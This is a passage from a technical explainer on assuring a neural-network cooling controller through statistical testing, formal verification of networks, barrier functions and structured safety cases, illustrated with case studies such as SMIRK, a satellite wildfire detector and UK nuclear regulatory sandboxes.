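The total is about 0.1 losses a year, or one in ten years. This counts the top row as zero, but at 95% confidence, 100,000 episodes without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 100,000. Because slow heating is so common, that rate would add 0.05 losses a year. Errors in the simulator and in the shares also carry over into the estimate.

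Taken literally, the regulators' statement is too strong. The formula for failure-free tests works for any component, including one that nobody understands. This is an advantage over classical risk assessment, which assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). The regulators' statement is easier to defend if it means that no method gives a trustworthy figure for AI in general. The 2021 method counts wrong labels, which may or may not endanger a plant. For a network that interprets camera images, nobody can list the conditions it will meet or say how often each occurs, so the operational profile is a guess.

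The cooling network is an easier case because it has a few inputs, a frozen model, a physical process that engineers can simulate and a result that a thermometer can measure. Its developer could reasonably defend a claim of one loss of control a year, using rig tests to support the simulator and three failure-free vessel-years to confirm the rate. A claim of one loss in ten years would depend mostly on the simulator. A claim of one loss in 1,000 years would require 3,000 failure-free vessel-years or a simulator more accurate than anyone could demonstrate, so the trip would have to provide that level of protection. Mathematical proof can cover every input within a stated range, including untested ones, but it also depends on a model of the plant.

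## Mathematical proof of controller behaviour

Network verification checks the cooling network on every input in a chosen region, whereas even 100,000 simulated episodes check it only on the readings that occur in them. The developer specifies the region, such as every combination of readings with the temperature at or above 372 °C, and a condition on the output, such as a fully open valve. A program called a verifier then proves that the condition holds throughout the region, finds an input that breaks it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

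### A proof by hand

A very small network shows how this works. It has one input *x* between 0 and 1, two units, and the output:

*y* = max(0, 2*x* − 1) + max(0, 0.5 − *x*)

Suppose the developer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.2. Tests at *x* = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on never give a *y* above 1, but they leave infinitely many values of *x* untested.

A verifier calculates with ranges instead of single values. In bound propagation, it works out the range of each unit in turn:

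- 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output is at most 1.
- 0.5 − *x* lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the second unit's output is at most 0.5.
- The sum *y* is therefore at most 1.5.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The first unit reaches its maximum at *x* = 1 and the second at *x* = 0, but the calculation adds the two maxima as if *x* could have both values at once.

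The verifier can tighten the bound by branching, which means dividing the problem into smaller cases. Splitting the range at *x* = 0.5 gives:

| Range of *x* | First unit at most | Second unit at most | *y* at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two halves cover the whole region, so *y* is at most 1 everywhere, which proves the property. If the developer had asked for a limit of 0.9, the verifier would have found the counterexample *x* = 1.

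Better bounds can make branching unnecessary. If *z* lies between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is at most the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Substituting 2*x* − 1 for *z* shows that the first unit's output is at most *x*. Similarly, the second unit's output is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Their sum is at most (1 + *x*)/2, which is at most 1. This works without a split because both bounds depend on *x*, which preserves the connection between the units.

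A counterexample is useful too. The readable formula discussed earlier opens the valve too late during rapid heating. A verifier could show this with the counterexample of a temperature at 373 °C and rising at 3 °C per second, where the valve must be fully open but the formula opens it to only 95%. The developer could replay that case in the simulator and train a network on similar ones.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

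The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large lookup table. Each network receives five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. One requirement is that "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

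In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex and used it on these networks. Each network has 300 units of the type in the example above, and each unit has two modes, in which it either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once every unit's mode is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard linear programming can answer the question. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a common method for solving linear programs. It first ignores the modes, then repairs units whose outputs do not fit their inputs, and considers a unit's two modes separately only when repairs are not enough.

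The original checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The annual competition still uses ACAS Xu, with 186 combinations of a network and a property. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186, usually in a few seconds each and always within the limit of 116 seconds. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A deliberately simple verifier that computes bounds but never branches proved only 54 of the 139.

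### Network size and solve rates

The competition's other problems show how far the methods reach. The last three rows of this table concern networks inside control loops:

| Problem set | Parameters in each network | Inputs | Problems | Solved by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Tiny ImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
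| VGGNet16 images | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| Stability of learned controllers | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| Learned safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 100% |
| Adaptive cruise control | Not stated | Not stated | 50 | 100% |

The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It combines linear bounds with branching and runs on a graphics processor. The perfect scores for control loops come from very small networks, and even these problems were hard for most tools. Only two verifiers proved any of the stability properties.

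The difficulty depends on how many units can switch modes within the region, as well as on the network's size. A unit that stays in one mode throughout the region adds no branches, as with both units in the hand-worked example after the split, so a huge network can be manageable if the region is tiny. In one set of indoor camera images, the best verifiers settled 99 of 100 problems, but the permitted camera movement was on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Conversely, one of the competition's problem sets contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more units that can switch modes, which makes the proof harder.

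Proofs still tend to take more computation as networks get larger. Ladner and colleagues report that, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 6.6% of the cases for one image network and 14.3% for a wider version. Both networks had been trained to make proofs easier. In the worst case the number of branches doubles with every additional unit, so faster computers can only partly compensate. A developer who wants a proof is better off with the smallest network that can perform the task, trained to make the proof easier.

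The cooling network is a promising candidate for proof because it has only 128 units and about 5,000 parameters, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, although it has ten inputs instead of five. If a verifier can prove or disprove its properties in minutes, the developer can repeat the check after every retraining, which is impossible with a trial of three failure-free vessel-years. The competition's new file format also allows properties that involve two networks, so the developer could check whether the old and retrained networks' commands differ by more than 5 percentage points for any reading in the operating domain, not just the recorded ones.

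### Reachable states

Closed-loop verification combines the network with a model of the plant, because a proof about single commands does not show that the vessel stays cool over time.

One approach is to calculate the reachable states. The analysis starts with a set of possible states, such as all temperatures from 369 to 371 °C with the valve in any position. It computes a set that contains every state the vessel could be in one cycle later, then repeats the calculation from that set. If no set reaches 380 °C within 6,000 cycles, the network keeps the vessel below that temperature for ten minutes from every starting state.

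The calculated sets have to err on the large side, and the excess can build up. Suppose *e* is the difference between the actual and target temperatures, and the controller halves it in every cycle:

next *e* = *e* − 0.5*e*

If each cycle replaces *e* with *e* − 0.5*e*, and *e* starts between 0 and 1, it lies between 0 and 0.5 after one cycle. A simple range calculation treats the two *e*'s in the formula as unrelated, so it gives a minimum of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and a maximum of 1 − 0 = 1. The width of this range grows by half in each cycle, so after ten cycles it is about 58, while the true width is about 0.001. The proof would fail even though the controller works perfectly. Verifiers reduce this problem with shapes called zonotopes and star sets, which record how the variables depend on one another. The straight-line bounds in the hand-worked example succeeded for the same reason.

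### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A certificate can cover unlimited time without following the system step by step. A barrier function gives every state a number *B* that meets three conditions:

- *B* is zero or less in every starting state.
- *B* is above zero in every unsafe state.
- If *B* is zero or less now, it is still zero or less after the next step.

The system can then never reach an unsafe state. For the vessel and its trip, let *T* be the temperature and *r* the number of seconds until the valve is fully open, which is at most 2.6 when the trip acts. A suitable function is:

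*B* = *T* + 5*r* − 393

Until the trip acts, *T* is at most 380 °C, so *B* is at most 380 + 13 − 393 = 0. After that, *T* rises by at most 0.5 and 5*r* falls by 0.5 every tenth of a second, so *B* cannot increase. When *r* reaches zero, the heating has stopped. Damage at 400 °C would require *B* to be at least 7, so it cannot occur. The proof does not depend on any property of the network, so it holds for any network.

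A similar argument can show that the network limits the temperature without relying on the trip. Suppose a verifier has proved that the network commands a fully open valve at every temperature from 372 °C upwards, whatever the other readings. If heating never exceeds 3 °C per second, the developer can use *B* = *T* + 3*r* − 379.8. The same steps then show that the temperature never rises above 379.8 °C and the trip never has to act. The barrier function uses the verifier's result about the network's commands to show that this limit holds in every future cycle.

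A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at its target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step. For the controller that halves the temperature error, *e*² is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its value in each cycle. The system cannot leave any region where the function is below a chosen value, so a Lyapunov function can also define a safe set.

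If a trained network supplies the function, as with the learned barrier certificates described earlier, a verifier has to check the conditions over the whole range of states. The competition's safety certificates work this way, and each problem combines the certificate, the controller and the plant model into a single network. Verifiers proved six of the 12 certificates and found counterexamples to the other six, so a trained certificate is weak evidence of safety until someone has verified it. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that Lyapunov methods do not apply to every kind of AI system.

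### Errors in the plant model

The proof that the network keeps control leaves a margin of only 0.2 °C. If the valve took 2.7 seconds to open fully instead of 2.6, the temperature could reach 380.1 °C. The proof would still be valid for the model but would no longer apply to the vessel, because the model assumes an opening time of 2.6 seconds.

The usual remedy is to prove the property for a range of plants. The developer might allow for a reaction time of up to 3 seconds and a thermometer that reads up to 1 °C low. With the temperature rising at 3 °C per second, the network would then have to open the valve fully at a reading of 380 − 9 − 1 = 370 °C, which is the vessel's normal temperature, so no useful controller could meet the requirement. The developer therefore needs a range wide enough to include the real vessel but narrow enough to allow a proof. A monitor can then time every valve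 movement and raise an alarm if the reaction time leaves that range. The developer has to use test data to estimate how often this is likely to happen, because the proof does not give a failure rate.

### Rounding and faulty verifiers

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The size of the rounding error depends on the number format, the processor and the order of the additions, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines. A property that holds by a very small margin in the proof may therefore fail in service.

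The 2026 competition appears to contain an example. On the 50 adaptive cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while two other verifiers each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem must have counted as both proved and disproved. The likely reason is a rule that a counterexample missing the required output by no more than 0.0001 earns full points but does not overturn another verifier's proof.

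Developers can allow for rounding errors by proving slightly more than they need. For the cooling network, they might prove that the output before the final limit is at least 100.1% wherever the valve must be fully open. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error of such a small network should be far below 0.1 percentage points, but developers still have to calculate a bound for it. If the service computer uses 8-bit integers, the steps between values are much larger, and the proof should cover the integer version of the network.

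The verifier is also software and can be wrong. Eight of the competition's 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. Some of these were missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs. But a false proof can go unnoticed, because the organisers accept a proof unless another verifier finds a counterexample. One verifier reported proofs for all 200 problems in a set where the next best reported 123, and there is no way to tell from the scoring whether this was a real advance or an undetected error. In the long term, the organisers want to make verifiers write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. Until then, the vessel's developer can run two independently written verifiers and investigate any disagreement.

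### Properties that nobody can write down

A property must be stated mathematically before a verifier can check it. "Fully open above 372 °C" is easy to state this way, but nobody can list the pixel values that make an image contain a pedestrian. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a US National Science Foundation workshop report, names the difficulty of formalising such properties as a limit of formal verification, along with the difficulty of verifying large networks.

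Researchers often prove local robustness instead, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of one image changes by a small amount. This covers a vast number of images, but they all look like the original. A proof for one pedestrian in a red coat does not cover another in a grey one. The proof also assumes that the original image is labelled correctly. Even these limited proofs are hard to get. One of the competition's networks classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 66.0% when each pixel was allowed to change by 2/255 of its range.

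Another approach uses a second network to define the set of images. One of the competition's problem sets uses a network that generates road images with a vehicle at a chosen distance. The verifier then checks a property over a few inputs, including the distance, instead of thousands of pixels. The best verifiers settled 20 of 21 problems. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and real roads may look different.

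Zheng and colleagues would instead concentrate proofs on the parts of the system that people can specify. In their example, a vision component outputs the label "pedestrian" along with the position, the uncertainty, the supporting evidence and the conditions under which the result should be reliable. Engineers can then prove a conditional statement about the rest of the system, for example that the car stops in time if the vision component outputs every pedestrian within 50 metres. They still need evidence from testing that the condition holds.

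### AI-written proofs for conventional software

Proofs about conventional software have existed for decades, but they required so much expert work that they were practical for few projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

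*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) describes a project that automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Fuzz tests feed a library large amounts of varied data to try to make it crash. Claude then had to prove that no input could cause a crash, just as a network verifier checks a whole region of inputs instead of sample readings. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

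Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points and every input below 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) gives their total length as 180 million lines. OpenNET puts the proof for one program at about 600,000 lines for 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

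Nobody has to read the proof or trust the AI that wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs suits language models because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. People still have to read the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, so specifying the right property becomes the main difficulty as proofs become easier to produce.

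This matters for the vessel because its safety depends mostly on conventional code. A program that never crashes could still compare the temperature with 830 °C instead of 380 °C, so the developer needs stronger properties than the absence of crashes. For the trip, these might be:

- Whenever the reading is 380 °C or higher, the program commands the valve fully open in the same cycle.
- It does the same if the reading is missing or outside the thermometer's range.
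- Once the trip has acted, only a manual reset can release it.
- No data from the network can change any of these responses.

The specification fits on one page, and the trip's program is probably much smaller than the 18,000 instructions in OpenNET's example. The developer could have similar proofs written for the watchdog, the conventional temperature controller and the code that switches between controllers. If the proofs apply to the compiled program, the developer does not have to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are common in ordinary computers and harder to model than RISC-V.

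Cheaper proofs could also change design choices. If a proved monitor costs little more than a tested one, the ALARP duty makes it harder to justify leaving out the proof. A designer might add a second fallback that would previously have cost too much to verify. These proofs do not cover a stuck valve, a thermometer that reads low or a power failure.

A software proof can show that the program loads the network's right weights, performs the right multiplications and does not crash, but not that the weights produce good commands. If a badly trained network responds late to a worn valve, a perfectly verified program will reproduce that late response.

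AI may also help prove properties of the network itself. Two researchers had Claude write the code for a verifier, Vibecheck, over two months. It came second in the competition, and none of its answers counted as incorrect. Better verifiers will let developers prove more properties of more networks, but developers will still have to define those properties. They have no definition of the best valve position at each moment, so the claim that the cooling network outperforms a conventional controller still depends on tests.

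## Putting the evidence together in a safety case

The safety case connects the developer's timing budgets, fault-injection results, test records and proofs to the conclusion that the vessel is safe, which no single document shows on its own. An assessor can then see which document supports each statement, and what else would lose support if either turned out to be wrong.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

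*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim.

Developers can easily leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim, because it seems obvious. For example, "three vessels each ran for a year without losing control" is evidence, and "the network loses control at most once a year" is a claim. The argument is the statistical rule for failure-free tests, together with its conditions, such as the trial resembling normal service. People are unlikely to check these conditions if they aren't written down.

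The main claim in the vessel's safety case is that damage will occur at most once in 1,000 years, or 0.001 times a year. The developer argues that damage can occur only if the network loses control and the trip fails, or if one shared fault disables both.

rate of damage = network's losses of control per year × trip's probability of failure on demand + rate of shared faults

Suppose the developer allows one loss of control a year, one trip failure in 2,000 demands and 0.0004 shared faults a year. The total is 1 × 0.0005 + 0.0004 = 0.0009 a year, just within the target. Each of the three numbers becomes a claim that needs its own evidence.

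The argument also depends on a fourth claim, that damage cannot happen in any other way. Only the hazard analysis can support this claim. For example, if a heater fault warmed the vessel at 10 °C per second instead of 5, the temperature would rise 26 °C during the trip's reaction time and reach 406 °C, even though the network and the trip had both worked as designed.

Many developers draw the structure as a diagram. Paterson and colleagues use Goal Structuring Notation, in which goals are claims, strategies show how the developer divides those claims, and solutions are evidence. Separate symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications. The maximum heating rate would appear as an assumption attached to the main claim, where a reviewer could question it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also requires a stated scope and treats the system as unsafe until the arguments show otherwise.

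### Raising and answering a defeater

A defeater is a stated reason the argument might fail. It can cast doubt on the evidence ("the trial's log has an 11-day gap"), the reasoning ("the trial did not resemble normal service") or the claim itself ("the network lost control twice last month"). The developer records each defeater and its answer in the safety case, and the claim stays open until someone independent accepts the answer.

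For example, a reviewer might write that all three vessels in the trial had new valves. If so, the trial provides no evidence about worn valves. The plant records suggest that rapid heating with a worn valve would occur about once a year if the two conditions were unrelated. A network that failed every time this happened would use up its whole allowance on that combination alone.

The developer could answer the defeater with 60 rig runs that combine rapid heating with a worn valve. If the network keeps control in all 60, the failure rate for that combination is at most about 5%, at 95% confidence. That is up to 0.05 losses of control a year, which the developer has to include in the total. If the network fails in 20 of the runs, the defeater stands. The developer can retrain the network, or narrow the claim to vessels whose owners replace valves before they wear that far.

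An answer such as "the team considers this unlikely" would not be enough, because it contains no new evidence.

### The vessel's evidence table

The table below is a summary of the invented vessel's safety case. Testing and proof have separate rows because they support different claims.

| Line of evidence | Claim | Supporting document | Acceptance threshold | Main doubt | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
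| Architecture | The trip keeps the vessel below 400 °C whatever the network commands | Derivation of the switching rule, component failure data and recovery tests | Peak of at most 395 °C in every test; at most 1 failure in 2,000 demands | The tests may miss the worst starting state | Functional safety assessor from another company |
| Training | The data cover the operating domain | Data requirements and coverage report | 200 episodes in each of 27 combinations, 20 of them from physical equipment | The simulated worn valve may differ from a real one | Verification team with its own data |
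| Explanation | The network responds sensibly to heating rate and coolant pressure | Report on faithfulness tests | The command changes as predicted in 190 of 200 replayed episodes | The episodes may leave out the important cases | Analyst who did not choose the method |
| Fault tolerance | Shared faults cause damage at most 0.0004 times a year | Analysis of shared causes and fault-injection report | The cautious estimate, not the average, is within the limit | Failure records are sparse | Reliability engineer from outside the project |
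| Speed | The trip opens the valve fully within 2.6 seconds | End-to-end timing budget and load tests | Calculated bound and every measured time within 2.6 seconds | A rare delay may be missing from both | Test engineers who did not design the system |
| Testing | The network loses control at most once a year | Rig report and plant trial | Three vessel-years without a loss | Future conditions may differ from the trial | Statistician and plant inspectors |
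| Proof | The trip's program commands full opening at every reading of 380 °C or more | Specification, proof and compiled program | The proof checker accepts the proof | The specification may be wrong | Engineer who wrote neither the specification nor the program |

The architecture, fault tolerance and testing rows supply the three numbers in the calculation. Speed and proof support the figure for the trip, since a trip that always acted late would fail on every rapid rise in temperature. Training and explanation supply no number, but they give the assessor some reason to expect good results in conditions that did not arise during the trial. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) similarly builds the safety case around causes, so that developers can see what each kind of evidence contributes.

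### When one row can make up for another

Suppose the owner ends the plant trial after one vessel-year without a loss of control. At 95% confidence, this supports a claim of at most three losses a year, so the testing row misses its threshold. A more reliable trip could make up for the shortfall. Because the trip might now face more than one demand a year, its target is set in dangerous failures per hour. If component records and a review of its simple design support a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, the trip contributes about 0.00044 failures a year. Adding 0.0004 for shared faults gives 0.00084, which is still within the yearly target.

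The better trip is enough to support the safety claim. But the developer must still show, under the ALARP duty, that the network is preferable to a conventional controller, and the trip is not evidence of that.

If a technician calibrates every thermometer against a faulty reference, so that they all read 8 °C low, the trip acts at a true temperature of 388 °C, which is 1 °C past the latest safe point. At the worst heating rate, the vessel then reaches 401 °C. More tests of the network cannot make up for this. If the test thermometer has the same error, a true peak of 387 °C is recorded as 379 °C, and the tester counts a loss of control as a success. A hundred vessel-years of such results would be no stronger evidence than one. The developer has to remove the shared cause, for instance by calibrating the trip's thermometer against a different reference.

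Strong evidence can therefore make up for weak evidence only if the same mistake would not spoil both.

### SMIRK: emergency braking for pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, a neural network classifies the object as a pedestrian or not from a camera image, and conventional code applies the brakes.

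The team claimed that the learned component was safe within a deliberately small operating domain: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The AMLAS process still required 34 items of evidence, including requirements, data sets, test reports and a log of known errors.

SMIRK can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. The network alone made too many false detections, partly because it mistook pyramids for people. The team therefore added a check that rejects images unlike the training data. An independent test on 208,884 images gave these results:

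| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses, within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The check made up for the network's weakness on false detections, but the system missed almost 18 times as many pedestrians. The team could accept this because the result was still within the 7% limit. In the developers' tests, the check had raised the share of missed pedestrians only from 0.28% to 0.31%, so without the independent data they would not have known how much it increased misses.

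Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but their figures leave two doubts. The first concerns the last row of the table. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The measured rate was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

The second doubt is about which pedestrians the system misses. The check caused 2,762 additional misses, including 2,546 images of men and 13 of women. All the additional misses were within 50 metres. If men and women appeared equally often at that distance, as they did in the data as a whole, the system missed between 8% and 9% of the men there. That is above the 7% limit, but the average for all pedestrians does not show it. Under its requirements, SMIRK must recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

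In the full simulation, SMIRK braked as soon as it could in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK also braked correctly in 25 slight variations of these scenarios, and never braked for the other objects. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, fifty successes would support only the claim that SMIRK fails to brake at most 6% of the time.

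The safety case does not prove that the network is safe on real roads. The simulator contains almost nothing except pedestrians and simple shapes, so the tests could not show how the network handles cyclists, dogs or road signs. With the check in place, the network missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians. The check worked so poorly at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

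### The satellite wildfire detector

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) presents a safety case for a network that would run on small satellites and send alerts about fires in Oregon to the ground. The main claims are that the network would find at least 95% of active fires, place each one within 180 metres of its true position, and raise no more than 52 false alarms a month.

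The developers first tested the network on 1,000 small image tiles. It missed the fire in eight of them and raised no false alarms. The paper reports this as finding 99.2% of fires, a figure that is correct only if every tile contained a fire. The developers analysed the network's results before choosing which scores would count as a miss or a false alarm.

A separate team then collected images from regions such as New Zealand, North Dakota and Tokyo. The network failed on every urban image, with many false detections. It also put the fire in the wrong place in one other image, and the cause was still unknown when the paper appeared. The team recorded that the network is unsuitable for urban areas. Recording such a limit is a legitimate way to answer a defeater, but it narrows the claim considerably, because the original requirements included urban land and fires near towns endanger the most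 people.

The last test ran the network on real satellite images of Oregon with simulated satellite passes. No reliable record of the true fires was available for the same moments, so people judged the results by eye, using three levels of strictness:

| Grading | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The network met the 95% target under all three gradings, but whether it met the false-alarm limit depended on the grading. The paper describes the 96 false alarms as marginally over the limit of 52, although they are nearly twice the limit. It also doesn't show that the simulated passes add up to a month of operation.

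The limit is questionable too. It comes from FIRMS, a NASA service that raises about 52 false alarms a month among 5,000 detections across the United States. That is about 1% of detections. The new network's rate was about 3% under the moderate grading. If the developers had set the limit as a percentage, the network would have failed under two of the three gradings.

The network had not yet flown on the satellites when the paper appeared, so its performance in orbit was unproven. The best evidence in the case is the urban failure, which a separate team found by looking for faults.

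### Cases closer to a learned controller

Both of these networks interpret images rather than deciding how far to move a valve or a brake. The AI Clinician, which Paterson and colleagues describe briefly, is more like a controller. It uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each dose can change the next readings, as the cooling network's commands can. The main difference is that the AI Clinician advises clinicians rather than giving the drugs itself.

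Festor's team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician and found the early stages hardest, because the condition and its treatment are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe before they could work out how the network might contribute to them. These stages are easier for the vessel's developer, who has a clear limit of 400 °C.

The delivery vehicle used to try out AMLAS-RL did have a learned controller, but only in simulation. Denney and Pai have worked on the later part of the safety case for uncrewed vehicles that taxi with the help of a neural network. They propose indicators to monitor in service and a recovery action for each problem. The vessel's developer can borrow from all these cases, but none is a complete model.

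### The UK nuclear sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators work through a proposed use of a technology before anyone applies for permission. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes the first nuclear sandbox, in 2023. The sandbox covered a robot that handles radioactive material in a glove box and AI that helps decide which parts of a plant to inspect.

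Adelard wrote a mock safety case for the participants to challenge. Its main claim was that the system is acceptably safe. Three claims supported this: the requirements are good enough, the system meets them at first, and it will go on meeting them. The last claim is easy to neglect because test reports cover only past behaviour.

The participants did not think anyone could yet assign a failure rate to an AI component, and worried that attempts to do so would encourage the wrong behaviour. If a failure could have serious consequences, they advised assuming that the component will fail (a failure probability of 1). The key change was to replace the glove box with a container strong enough to withstand every force the robot arm could apply in a fault. The safety claim would then depend on the container's strength, which engineers know how to calculate.

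ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on the second sandbox, which ended in March 2026 and covered weld inspection and nuclear waste handling, both with frozen networks that analyse images. The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposals would conflict with existing regulation, but they had limited information, and the report is not a formal regulatory position. ONR expects that, in the near term, evidence will have to be defined for each application in proportion to the AI's role and the risk.

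The proposed targets show how much the evidence could vary:

| Use | Target or current performance | What limits the harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects in X-rays of welds | Target: find 90% of serious defects, at 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the serious defects and a sample of the cleared images |
| Judging how runny waste sludge is | Target: be right on at least two of every three drops | A qualified person decides how far to fill the container |
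| Finding items of more radioactive waste | About 80% detection now; the aim is to match the manual process, which makes no sorting errors | A conventional gamma detector checks the items that the AI identifies |

The weld target matches current industry practice. The network could meet it by finding 29 serious defects in a row, according to the formula for failure-free tests. But good manufacturing makes real defects scarce, so the developers may have to use artificial images, and would then have to show that these resemble real defects.

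Some protections guard against only one kind of error. The gamma detector, for example, can reject an ordinary item that the AI picked out by mistake. But if it scans only the items the AI picks out, it cannot detect a radioactive item that the AI missed.

### Do safety cases confirm what developers already believe?

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The work had become a paperwork exercise and missed the danger it should have found.

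Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and give less weight to contrary evidence. She recommends that they look for ways the system could be unsafe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also acknowledges the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very difficult to write and review.

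Learned controllers may make the problem worse, because reviewers rely more on data, tests and measures of success that the developer chose. Ready-made argument patterns add another risk. Paterson and colleagues recommend them because they save effort and spread good practice, but warn that using a pattern where it doesn't apply could be dangerous.

One remedy is to have independent reviewers challenge the safety case. This worked for the wildfire detector, where a separate team found the urban failures, and for SMIRK, where tests on separate data exposed a drawback of the check. But the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, and the review found that the adviser had not done the job properly. Independent reviewers help only if they have the time, skill and authority to reject the case. The vessel's owner could pay them for their time whatever they conclude, and ask them to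 submit a minimum number of serious defeaters.

Explicit defeaters come closest to what Leveson asks for, because they make the search for failures part of the safety case. The record also helps an assessor judge how hard the team looked. Finding only three trivial defeaters in a 200-page safety case suggests that the team didn't look very hard. A developer can still write weak objections that are easy to rebut, so people outside the team should raise at least some of them.

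Fixing thresholds in advance also prevents ambiguous results. If the wildfire team had chosen one grading before the last test, the result would have been a clear pass or fail. The vessel's developer can date and sign the threshold column before the first test and give the assessor a copy to keep. Anyone who later wants to change a threshold then has to explain why in the safety case.

These measures address the criticism of bias fairly well, but they cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of. Paterson and colleagues report that one such hazard emerged after an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer entered clinical use. The system could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue, and the team had to revisit its hazard analysis. A safety case needs an owner who reads the operating records and reopens claims when they no longer hold.

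### Evidence held by a supplier

The vessel's owner may buy the network from another company, which then holds the training data, the rejected models and most of the test results. In the UK nuclear industry, legal accountability stays with the dutyholder, the organisation responsible for the site. ONR allows dutyholders to pass some governance work to suppliers, but expects the dutyholders themselves to have enough expertise to understand how the AI can fail and to judge whether it meets their needs.

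Suppliers may resist disclosure to protect trade secrets or to avoid liability. The industrial partners in the SMIRK project were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, although the system ran only in a simulator. The researchers had to remove most of the information about who had contributed what. An owner who waits until after the purchase to ask for evidence has little bargaining power, so the contract for the cooling network should include:

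- access for the owner's assessor to the training records, the test data and the failed tests, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary
- an exact copy of the approved network, with a checksum so that the owner can confirm which version is running
- a ban on changes without the owner's written approval, and advance notice of any change to the supplier's own software or data sources
- prompt reports of failures at other customers' plants
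- continued access to the evidence if the supplier closes or stops supporting the product.

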